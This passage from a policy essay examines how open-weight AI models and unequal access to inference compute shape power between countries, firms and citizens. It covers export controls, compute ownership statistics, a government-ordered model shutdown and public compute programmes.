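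A village school that wants K3 will therefore probably use it on someone else's computers, giving up some of the privacy and control that Alexander and others value in open weights. The school can still choose among suppliers, because anyone with enough chips can offer the same model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) makes this point about DeepSeek R1, an earlier Chinese model: because the weights were public, the cost of renting chips limited the price, and no single vendor could set it.

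Large installations also get more out of each chip. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators with very fast connections between them, because inference is more efficient when more chips can exchange data quickly. LMSYS (2026), the group behind a rival program for running models, reached 2,633 tokens a second per chip by using one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers. Openzeka's server reached about 220 per chip. The two tests used different workloads, so the twelvefold difference only roughly indicates how much scale and careful engineering can add.

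Owners can also trade total output for speed. In SemiAnalysis's tests on programming work, a B300 chip handled 7,855 tokens a second when each user got 30 tokens a second, but only 2,027 when each user got 200. The cost rose from 8 to 31 cents per million tokens, so an actor in a hurry can pay about four times as much per token for answers that arrive more than six times as fast. The chip's totals are much higher than Openzeka's, apparently because they include the text that the model reads.

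### More copies, or more work on each task

An actor with many servers can run many copies of the model. The cloud company CoreWeave fits up to nine copies of K3 on a rack of 72 chips, at eight chips per copy. If the work divides into separate pieces, such as letters to translate, the copies don't need to communicate, and output grows almost in proportion to the number of chips. The table compares one eight-chip server with 100,000 chips, using speeds from Openzeka and rental prices from SemiAnalysis, which are lower for the largest buyers.

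| | 8 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of K3 | 1 | 12,500 |
| Requests answered at once | 64 | 800,000 |
| Tokens written per second for each request | 27 | 27 |
| Tokens written per second in total | 1,759 | 22 million |
| Rent per hour | $24 | $226,000 |

The other use of extra chips is to do more computation on each task, so that the model can reason at greater length, check its work, or start again when it gets stuck. But an owner of 100,000 chips cannot put them all into one line of reasoning, because each token depends on the ones before it. The fastest of these measurements for a single user, LMSYS's 423 tokens a second with speculative decoding, is only 2.3 times the speed Openzeka got from one server.

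To use the rest of the chips on the same problem, the owner has to run many attempts side by side and choose among the results. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a server can make one attempt an hour. The owner of 12,500 servers has a 71 per cent chance of solving the problem within an hour, while the owner of one server needs about 17 months to make as many attempts. If the model instead solves the problem half the time, the owner of one server will probably have an answer within a few hours, and the larger owner's extra servers are mostly wasted.

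The calculation overstates the large owner's advantage, because attempts by similar copies are not really independent. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt among thousands of failures, which is easy when the task is to open a locked system but much harder when it is to write the best speech.

### Ord's argument about open weights

The philosopher Toby Ord considered what this kind of scaling means for open weights in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He measures computing power in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Earlier research suggested that one more order of magnitude of inference compute on a task often helps as much as 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude of pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb:

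effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By the rule, a model that gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute (4 orders of magnitude more) should perform like a model with about 600 times as much pre-training compute (2.8 orders of magnitude more).

When two actors have the same weights, the pre-training term is the same and only inference compute differs. The owner of 100,000 chips has 12,500 times as much compute as the owner of eight, or 4.1 orders of magnitude more. If the large owner puts all of it into one task, the rule gives an advantage of about 2.9 effective orders of magnitude, equivalent to a model trained with about 740 times as much compute. With the low end of the range, 0.5, the factor would be about 110. In practice the large owner will want to work on more than one problem. It could work on 125, each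 with 100 times the small owner's compute, and have an advantage of 1.4 effective orders of magnitude on every one.

Ord warns against relying too much on the formula, because the gains depend on the task and many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more inference compute adds nothing. Getting past a plateau takes research by skilled engineers. He mentions that on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, and its results showed no plateau. But o3 was also a newer and better model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

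Ord concludes from this that inference scaling makes open weights less important. A developer pays once to improve a model through pre-training, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits, but each user has to pay again for improvements that come from inference. Open weights that need vast amounts of inference are therefore worth less to the people who download them, and are also less dangerous if someone wants to misuse them.

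Ord compares chatbots to Coca-Cola. Andy Warhol remarked that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and that "no amount of money can get you a better coke". Ord writes that chatbots were like this for a while, because about a dollar a day bought everyone AI help of the same quality. Once a model can use extra inference compute, people can again pay for better answers. When Ord wrote the essay, OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most compute.

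Events since then support only part of the argument. Ord considered a scenario in which pre-training had nearly stalled, but the publishers of open weights have kept paying for larger models. According to Shepparton News, the largest Chinese models before K3 had 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI then improved K3 through more post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model's skills. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, as K3 with substantially more of this training.

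*JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark made from Japanese financial certification exams, scored K3.1 Pro 3.5 points higher than K3, which has the same 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone who could already hold K3 in memory got that improvement without buying more memory, while everyone else was still shut out. In late November, People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) described K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world.

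### What experiments show about larger budgets

AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) contains some of the most detailed measurements of how much models gain from inference compute. Its main experiment tested six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI on programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limit. Within an attempt, a model could submit up to 999 answers. In one version of the test, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other it only confirmed that the answer had been saved.

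AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on the programming tests improved by about 25 per cent when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On mathematics and academic questions it improved by about 22 per cent, though the budget for one of those tests stopped at 5 million. In AISI's cyber tasks, a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The models solved around 8 per cent of these tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens.

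On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks this is because more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

Even where compute helps, the returns diminish. In earlier cyber tests, AISI found that every doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 50 to 100 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but takes fifty times as many extra tokens. On this pattern, a 12,500-fold advantage in compute raises the success rate by only 13 to 14 times as much as a single doubling, as long as the rate has room to rise.

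The same pattern appears in time horizons, a more practical measure based on the length of the tasks a model can complete. Here AISI required success in 80 per cent of attempts instead of half. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. Twenty times the compute therefore made the horizon about seven times as long.

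AISI also looked for the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 programming tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Agents needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for an hour's work. A week's work runs into the billions. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

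Many individuals can afford budgets of this size. A 100-million-token run of AISI's simulated attack cost at most $85, even with the more expensive of the models mentioned earlier. In an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used a billion tokens and made progress that would have taken an engineer weeks. At the same price per token as the AISI run, that would cost $850. On a single problem, a citizen with a few hundred dollars can therefore buy most of the improvement that researchers have measured so far. A ministry's advantage is that it can pay for thousands of such problems, or go far beyond the budgets that anyone has tested.

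That advantage may grow as models improve. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones. Among models released over the past year, it estimated that progress on cyber tasks was about 60 per cent faster with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If open-weight models follow the same pattern, each better release will be more useful to everyone, but most of all to those who can afford to run it for a long time.

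### Long runs, repeated attempts and defence

The largest owners can add far more parallel attempts than speed, so it matters how well many short attempts substitute for one long one. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks that require changing something step by step, such as a large program. *Infrathon* (2026) compared the two methods with equal chip time on tasks in which agents speed up AI software. One long run beat the best of two or four shorter runs in nine of twelve comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. On the smallest pieces of software, the best of four short runs did slightly better.

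An agent on a long run carries a long history, which can lead it to repeat old mistakes or give up too early. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a study of programming agents with sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents at first improved faster than repeated independent attempts would have, but fell behind as the sessions went on, so splitting the budget across several shorter sessions could work better. An owner with a lot of computing power can try both methods at once and keep whichever works, while an owner with little has to guess which to use, though published research can help.

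Compute can also help attackers and defenders unequally. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, with BOTS v1, in which agents investigate an attack on a company as its security staff would. On Cybench, success rose with the amount spent on each task, although some models gained much more than others. On BOTS v1, extra spending did not meaningfully improve results, and the best model reached the top score at a lower cost than many of its rivals. If this holds more widely, extra money helps attackers break in more than it helps defenders investigate, so a lack of money also holds defenders back less. The result covers only two sets of tasks, and it does not test the search for software flaws that a defender could fix in advance, where Garfinkel and Dafoe see the most hope for defence.

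### Cheaper tokens and smaller models

The strongest evidence against a lasting advantage from chips is that any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper to run. Some of the savings come from free software. On 16 chips, vLLM generated 118 tokens a second for one user of K3 without speculative decoding and 370 with it. Anyone could download the drafting model it uses on the day K3's weights came out.

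Smaller models also catch up with larger ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents an open model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Against four other open-weight models, most of them larger, the model came first on two benchmarks and second on eight more. At four bits each, its parameters would take up about 190 gigabytes, so they would fit on a single chip, while K3 needs eight chips of the same kind. In *JFinBench*, a recent DeepSeek model outscored three models with around a trillion parameters or more, although it has only about half as many. Size still matters for tests of knowledge, however, and larger models generally scored higher among the nine open-weight models in that study (a correlation of 0.82).

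Some developers design models for ordinary computers. Reuters reported on 10 August 2026 that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model meant to carry out tasks on a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card. A person who runs such a model at home is much closer to Alexander's free yeoman than one who rents a share of a K3 server. But the model has to be much smaller than K3, because a card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 64 billion four-bit parameters, about 2 per cent as many as K3 has.

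The best open models have become harder to run. DeepSeek R1 had 671 billion parameters and used 37 billion of them for each token. Moonshot's K3 has four times as many parameters and uses nearly three times as many per token. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek, did not price its model as a cheap substitute for American ones. Someone with modest hardware can therefore expect to run steadily better models but to stay some distance behind the best open ones, which themselves lag the best closed models.

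Whether falling prices shrink the gap in power depends on whether the task stays the same. If each doubling of compute adds five percentage points to the success rate, an actor with 16 times as much compute as another is 20 points ahead. Cheaper tokens raise both success rates equally, so the gap stays at 20 points until the richer actor gets close to 100 per cent. The poorer one then catches up. For a fixed task, such as understanding a tenancy contract or translating a law, cheap inference eventually makes rich and poor nearly equal. The advantage can persist if the richer side keeps making the task harder, as in the earlier example of the hundred legal claims.

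### Which political tasks reward more chips

Mass monitoring is the clearest case of work that can be split among many copies of a model. Software can assess each message or camera image independently, so 12,500 times as many copies can watch about 12,500 times as many people. Watching each additional person may be less valuable if the authorities start with those who interest them most, but the amount of monitoring they can do keeps rising with the number of chips. Few citizens' groups have any use for such capacity. A newspaper searching a ministry's published contracts, for example, needs enough compute to read them once, and further chips add little.

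Mass messaging can be split across chips just as easily, but extra chips stop helping much sooner. At Openzeka's speeds, one eight-chip server can generate about 152 million tokens a day, or 114 million words, which is enough to send a different 200-word letter to each of 570,000 people. Most campaigns would run out of addresses, money for delivery or readers' patience before they ran out of text, so a party with a hundred servers gains little over a party with one. Live conversation is an exception, because people expect an immediate answer. One server can handle about 64 conversations at once, so a party with 100,000 chips could hold 800,000.

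With the other kind of scaling, which spends more compute on a single hard problem, the benefit depends mostly on whether the model can test its answers. An intelligence service looking for a way into a rival's network can try thousands of ideas and see which works, so it can make use of a huge budget. A party leader who wants to know how to hold a coalition together has no such test. If political advice behaves like the medical answers in HealthBench, more compute soon stops helping, and a small opposition party can get advice about as good as the government's from the same weights. No study cited here has tested this with political questions. A government or platform that can test its ideas on millions of people could get some of the missing feedback, though that advantage would come as much from its access to the public as from its chips.

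## Who has the computing power: countries, companies and individuals

Researchers usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, measured in 8-bit calculations per second. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute HAI, puts the world's stock at 17.1 million units. If everyone on Earth had an equal share, about 480 people would have one H100 between them, and each could use it for three minutes a day.

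Shares of computing power are far from equal, and they depend on whether one counts chips by the country they are in, the company that owns them or the organisation that uses them.

### How chips compare with older sources of power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The table compares these shares with rounded 2024 figures for military spending, economic output and population.

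| Share of the world total, in per cent | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022 | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| Military spending | 37 | 12 | 51 |
| Economic output (GDP) | 26 | 17 | 57 |
| Population | 4 | 17 | 79 |

Compute is much more concentrated than the other three. Per inhabitant, the United States has about 80 times as much compute as the countries in the last column, compared with 14 times as much military spending and 9 times as much output. Some older sources of power are even more concentrated. The United States and Russia, for example, hold nearly nine tenths of all nuclear warheads, though warheads have few uses beyond deterrence and destruction.

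In the earlier formula, as a shared model improves, the power gap between two countries moves from the ratio of their old resources towards the ratio of their complementary inputs. The United States has about 1.5 times China's output and 3 times its military spending, but about 7 times its compute. If compute were the only complementary input, giving both countries the same model weights would therefore widen America's lead. China may do better on data or enforcers, which the formula also includes.

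America's allies have little AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, with Tawil, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reports that all of Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major known concentration of AI chips in operation. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have only about 5 per cent of the world's compute in 2031.

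Estimates for China vary because nobody has a full count of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch separately estimated that smuggled chips amounted to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, or roughly a third of China's total. That total would then be about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 12 per cent of Stanford's world figure, which is closer to the customs estimate of 10 per cent.

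Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

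### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five companies own most of the American share. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, several times as many as all Chinese companies together.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many H100-equivalents five leading developers were using in December 2025: about 1.7 million at OpenAI, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind, 1.2 million at Anthropic, 1 million at Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The figure for DeepMind could be from 1 to 2.5 million, because Google does not say how it divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers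 and its other products.

Together the five used about 6 million units, roughly a third of the world's stock. The remaining chips ran other companies' AI, including open-weight models on rented servers. Epoch AI warns that the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years, since their compute has been growing faster than the world's. Open-weight models would then have to run on whatever chips the leading closed developers had not booked.

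Governments own much less computing power than companies, and the figures for governments are older. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in March 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell. By then, Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, had become marginal. These figures leave out secret machines and the chips that governments rent. They also understate the computing power a government can control, because it can give orders to the companies on its territory.

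### Fast growth and a shortage of memory

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of the chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw calculating speed grew 2.6-fold. Li's index grew faster than raw speed because it also counts how fast chips read memory and exchange data.

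More capacity makes tokens cheaper only if demand grows more slowly, and so far demand seems to have grown faster. According to an informal analysis in the 1 June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the supply of tokens grows three to four times a year and demand about ten times. When chips are scarce, their owners can choose which customers to serve and raise prices for the others. A ministry with a long-term contract would hardly be affected, while a charity that buys tokens month by month could lose much of its supply.

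The shortage also affects people who want to run a model at home. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits next to an AI chip, limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. The companies that make this memory also make the memory in phones and computers. AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC (Android Authority, 3 December 2026).

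IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026. It also expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. The expansion of data centres is raising the price of memory, which a small open-weight model needs more than anything else, so it is becoming more expensive to run a model without relying on a data centre.

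### Renting chips and staying within someone's reach

Someone without chips can pay by the token for a model that a supplier runs, or rent a server by the hour and load any weights onto it. Renting makes the use of chips much more equally distributed than their ownership.

It also means that the supplier can stop the service by closing the account, and that a government can order the supplier to do so. Which governments can do this depends on more than the location of the servers. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) examine how much AI compute a country has on its territory, and which countries the data centres' owners and the chip makers come from. They studied nine cloud providers that together have about 70 per cent of the global market.

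ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine providers had AI chips in 132 clusters of data centres across 33 countries. Brazil was the only South American country with any of these clusters, and South Africa the only African one. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have such data centres run by their own companies. Most of the chips came from Nvidia.

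The census counts clusters regardless of their computing power, and it leaves out small local providers. The European Union has 27 clusters and the United States 26, although the American ones contain far more computing power. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) give a better indication of size by using the money invested in 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. Measured by investment, American companies operate 48 per cent of these projects. A country can therefore pay for a data centre and supply its electricity while the company that operates it is subject to the American government. American law can already compel such companies to hand over data that they store abroad.

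Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell products to governments that worry about depending on American companies and want more control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines these products and concludes that they often change the form of that dependence without ending it. For example, a server inside the country keeps data there, but its owner still needs the American supplier for new chips and updates.

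### The cut-off of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by switching both off for all users, including Americans.

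Britain asked for an exemption from the ban, but Washington replied that there was "zero chance", according to Stan (2026) in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July (*Fable’s Return and Fallout*). A few days later, a British parliamentary committee published a report on the country's exposure. The report argued that the episode showed how foreign powers could take away key technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

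The interruption lasted under three weeks and affected two models from one company, so many users could switch to a competitor. But it happened to one of America's closest allies, whose government could do nothing about it. Countries with less influence in Washington have good reason to expect the same treatment or worse.

An organisation that already had an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept working. By Epoch's estimate, it would have fallen back to what the best closed models could do about four months earlier. That is a modest loss for most purposes, so a copy is worth keeping even for those who prefer a closed model for daily use. But the copy protects a user only if the servers stay available, and an order to an American cloud company could have shut down the servers too.

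### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, US export controls mainly covered chip shipments. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in a third country. Epoch AI noted in its work on smuggling that the rules generally permitted this. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, moved to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

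Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains the rule. Since 19 November, exporters of advanced AI chips have needed a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or may face restrictions on future exports.

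The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, which is calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, either at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. That is enough to run K3 for thousands of people at once, but less than a thousandth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

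The rule still applies after chips are sold. If a data centre owner in a third country bought chips for local customers and later offers large amounts of computing time to a Chinese company, the change of use requires a licence. The US government currently uses this power against China and other embargoed countries, but a future government could apply it to other customers. A country that buys American chips therefore does not fully control how it may use them.

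Several middle-income countries also face new barriers. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The stated reason is the risk that the chips will end up in China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, which Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so an American cloud company can now bring chips into Brazil more easily than a Brazilian one can.

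The same rule abolished an export control category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025. American policy thus relaxed control over the weights and tightened control over the machines that run the models. If Amodei is right that open weights shift power to whoever has the chips, controlling the machines is more effective than controlling the weights.

### What open weights give a country without a frontier laboratory

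A country that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it without fear that a foreign government will switch it off. It can also adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built successive versions of its Sea-Lion models for South-East Asian languages on open models from Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. Competition between suppliers also holds down the price of open models.

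A middle-income state can afford to run an open model as a chatbot for its whole administration. Suppose 500,000 officials use K3 and one in fifty is waiting for an answer at any moment, which makes 10,000 simultaneous requests. If each eight-chip server handles 64 requests at once, as Openzeka measured, the state needs about 160 servers, which it could rent for around $33 million a year. If every official instead had an agent working around the clock, the state would need about 7,800 servers, at a cost of $1.6 billion a year. Better engineering would reduce both figures, but the difference between them would remain. Open weights make countries nearly equal in their use of chatbots, but much less so in their use of agents.

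Running an open model takes chips and electricity, which don't come with the weights. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank study that models trade in computing services among 85 countries, finds that cheap energy rarely gives poor countries an opening. Hardware makes up most of the cost and has much the same price everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. Slightly more expensive loans, unstable regulation or a customer's distrust can cancel the whole advantage.

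Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reach a similar result for richer countries. In their financial model, the most important factor is how soon a data centre can start working. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its lifetime, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest, mainly because they build fastest, and Germany ranks last.

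Vili Lehdonvirta, who co-wrote the Oxford census, has compared countries that produce compute to oil producers, since both control access to something everyone needs. The comparison makes poor countries' prospects look better than they are, because a poor country can be lucky enough to find oil, but data centres go where there is capital, trust and quick construction, which poor countries tend to lack. In an earlier census, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins divided the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training models, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to running them, and a "Compute Desert" with no public AI cloud. Open weights are of some use in the South, where the chips can run a model somebody else has trained. People in the Desert can only use open models over the internet, on machines in another country.

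Chinese officials present their country's open models as a remedy for these inequalities, saying that free models would help close an "intelligence gap" between rich and poor countries. The claim is partly right. A health ministry in Kenya can run or rent K3 without asking the US government. If K3 had been out in June 2026, the ministry would have had a better model than the British government could get from Anthropic's suspended service. But the gap in chips remains, and China, with about a tenth of the world's compute, has few to spare. Publishing weights suits China because whoever downloads a model pays to run it, so Chinese companies can win users abroad without having enough chips to serve them.

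Countries that rely on these releases depend on China for the next model. This is less risky than relying on an American service, because no one can take back a downloaded model. But if the releases stopped, the 4.4-month lag Mozilla measured between open and closed models would grow to 16.4 months after a year. If the length of tasks models can handle kept doubling every 5.5 months, as Mozilla measured, the best closed model would then handle tasks about eight times as long as the best open one (2^(16.4/5.5) ≈ 7.9). A country with the older model would still have a useful tool, but would be in a poor position against a rival that had kept up.

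Chinese companies could stop releasing open models for commercial reasons. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, and may come to want payment for their best work. Beijing could also forbid the releases. Washington could unintentionally slow them by restricting remote access to the foreign chips that Chinese developers rent for training. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The rule on remote access may therefore leave Brazil or Kenya with fewer of the open models that would have made them less dependent on the United States.

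Some governments may reasonably decide not to spend much on this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a country behind the frontier can gain more from adopting AI quickly than from controlling it, and that it can seek independence in some parts of the system while relying on foreigners for others. On that view, a government should rent the best model available, keep an open one ready as a backup, and own enough chips to run essential services on the backup. The European Union is moving in this direction. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of sovereignty, with the strictest European ownership requirements for the most sensitive work.

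### Plans to spread compute more evenly

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that publishing models is not enough to give everyone the benefit of AI. Anyone can run ordinary open-source software on an ordinary computer, but a large model needs chips, further training, people to operate it and oversight, which few organisations can supply. The paper therefore calls for public AI, meaning publicly accountable institutions that both build and run open models.

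In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model whose training data the public can inspect. A nonprofit project offered it to anyone over the internet. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as K3. Apertus shows that a small, rich country can produce a model, though not one close to the best open models.

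India has put more of its effort into chips. In March 2024 its government approved about $1.25 billion for a national AI programme. It planned to provide 10,000 chips, and by late 2025 it reported about 38,000. Researchers and startups that qualify can rent them for around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour, far less than they would otherwise pay. One beneficiary, Sarvam AI, received the use of 4,096 H100s to build models for Indian languages. But the programme has one chip for every 38,000 Indians. Even if every chip were an H100, together they would provide about 0.2 per cent of the world's AI compute, for a country with 18 per cent of the world's people.

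European plans are larger and slower. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If they used chips like the B300, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s, all five together would have the equivalent of 1.25 million H100s, less than OpenAI was using at the end of that year. The American public programme is much smaller. It began in 2024 as a pilot of a National AI Research Resource and has given computing time to several hundred research projects. All these schemes mainly serve scientists and companies. They may help a country keep its experts, but they do little for a tenants' association or an opposition newspaper.

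In a May 2024 podcast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, imagined that each person might receive a share of a future model's computing time, to use, sell or give away. If OpenAI had divided all its compute equally among its roughly one billion users at the end of 2025, each would have received about two and a half minutes of H100 time a day. Dividing the whole world's computing stock equally among all people would have given each person three minutes.

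These shares become more useful if people combine them. An eight-chip server that runs K3 equals about 20 H100s, so 10,000 people who pooled their three minutes could keep one running day and night. A trade union with a million members could run a hundred. But these figures hold only if companies and governments keep nothing for themselves. If people shared out a tenth of the world's compute, it would take 100,000 people to run one server, and only large, well-organised groups would gain much political use from it.

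If people could sell their shares of compute, sellers would benefit from the income, but the computing power could end up with those who could pay for it. Something similar happened when Russia privatised state property in the 1990s. Every citizen received a voucher, and many people who urgently needed money sold theirs cheaply to buyers who built up large holdings.

Zuckerberg's free allowance would narrow the ratio between the compute available to rich and poor people, but his auction for extra compute would widen it again, especially if a shortage raised the bids. Meta would decide how much of its compute goes to the allowance and how much to the auction, and that split would affect how equal the result is.

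An allowance on one company's machines would also leave people exposed to an order like the one that shut off Fable 5. A public voucher that people could spend with any supplier, on any open-weight model, would be harder to withdraw, because a government that wanted to silence a group would have to stop every supplier at home and abroad from serving that group.

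## Putting a model to work inside firms and governments

Suppose a city's housing office has the weights of K3 and a server to run it on, and wants the model to help with applications for rent support. Someone has to install the model, keep it running and replace it when a better one comes out. The records needed for an application may be in four old systems that spell the same tenant's name differently. Engineers have to connect the model to all four without letting every clerk see every file. Lawyers have to work out whether data protection law permits this, and whether a person must make the final decision. Managers have to test the model on old cases, change the procedure around it and decide who answers for mistakes. The office also needs enough money to try again if the first version fails.

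An organisation's ability to do all this is its integration capacity. Consultants sell part of it, but they cannot give a clerk the authority to act on the model's results, and they seldom know which of two conflicting records is right.

When Mozilla asked developers what stands in the way of putting a model to work, 27 per cent of the 1,411 who answered named the cost of infrastructure or compute, 26 per cent security, privacy or legal compliance, and 24 per cent maintenance. Only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. Open models reached production, meaning regular use outside a trial, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Suppliers of closed models usually include the security and privacy certificates that cautious customers want.

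Mozilla attributes the difficulty of putting open models into service more to poor tools than to small budgets, because larger companies had an advantage with closed models but not with open ones. Cost was a prominent complaint, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation, but developers who had given up on open models mentioned it no more often than those who had stayed. If Mozilla is right, large firms are no better than small ones at putting open models into service, though they may still gain more from using them.

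Even a model that has been installed and runs properly can produce bad results. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected what the doctor already suspected. Finding this error required people who understood both the data and hospital care.

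### Theories of who gains from a new technology

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether a state gains from a military innovation it knows all about depends on its ability to meet the financial and organisational requirements of adopting it. The financial requirements depend on how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational requirements depend on how far an armed force has to change its training, careers and idea of its own job. Horowitz's theory, called adoption-capacity theory, predicts that these changes will be hardest for organisations that are older, spend little on experiments or define their task narrowly.

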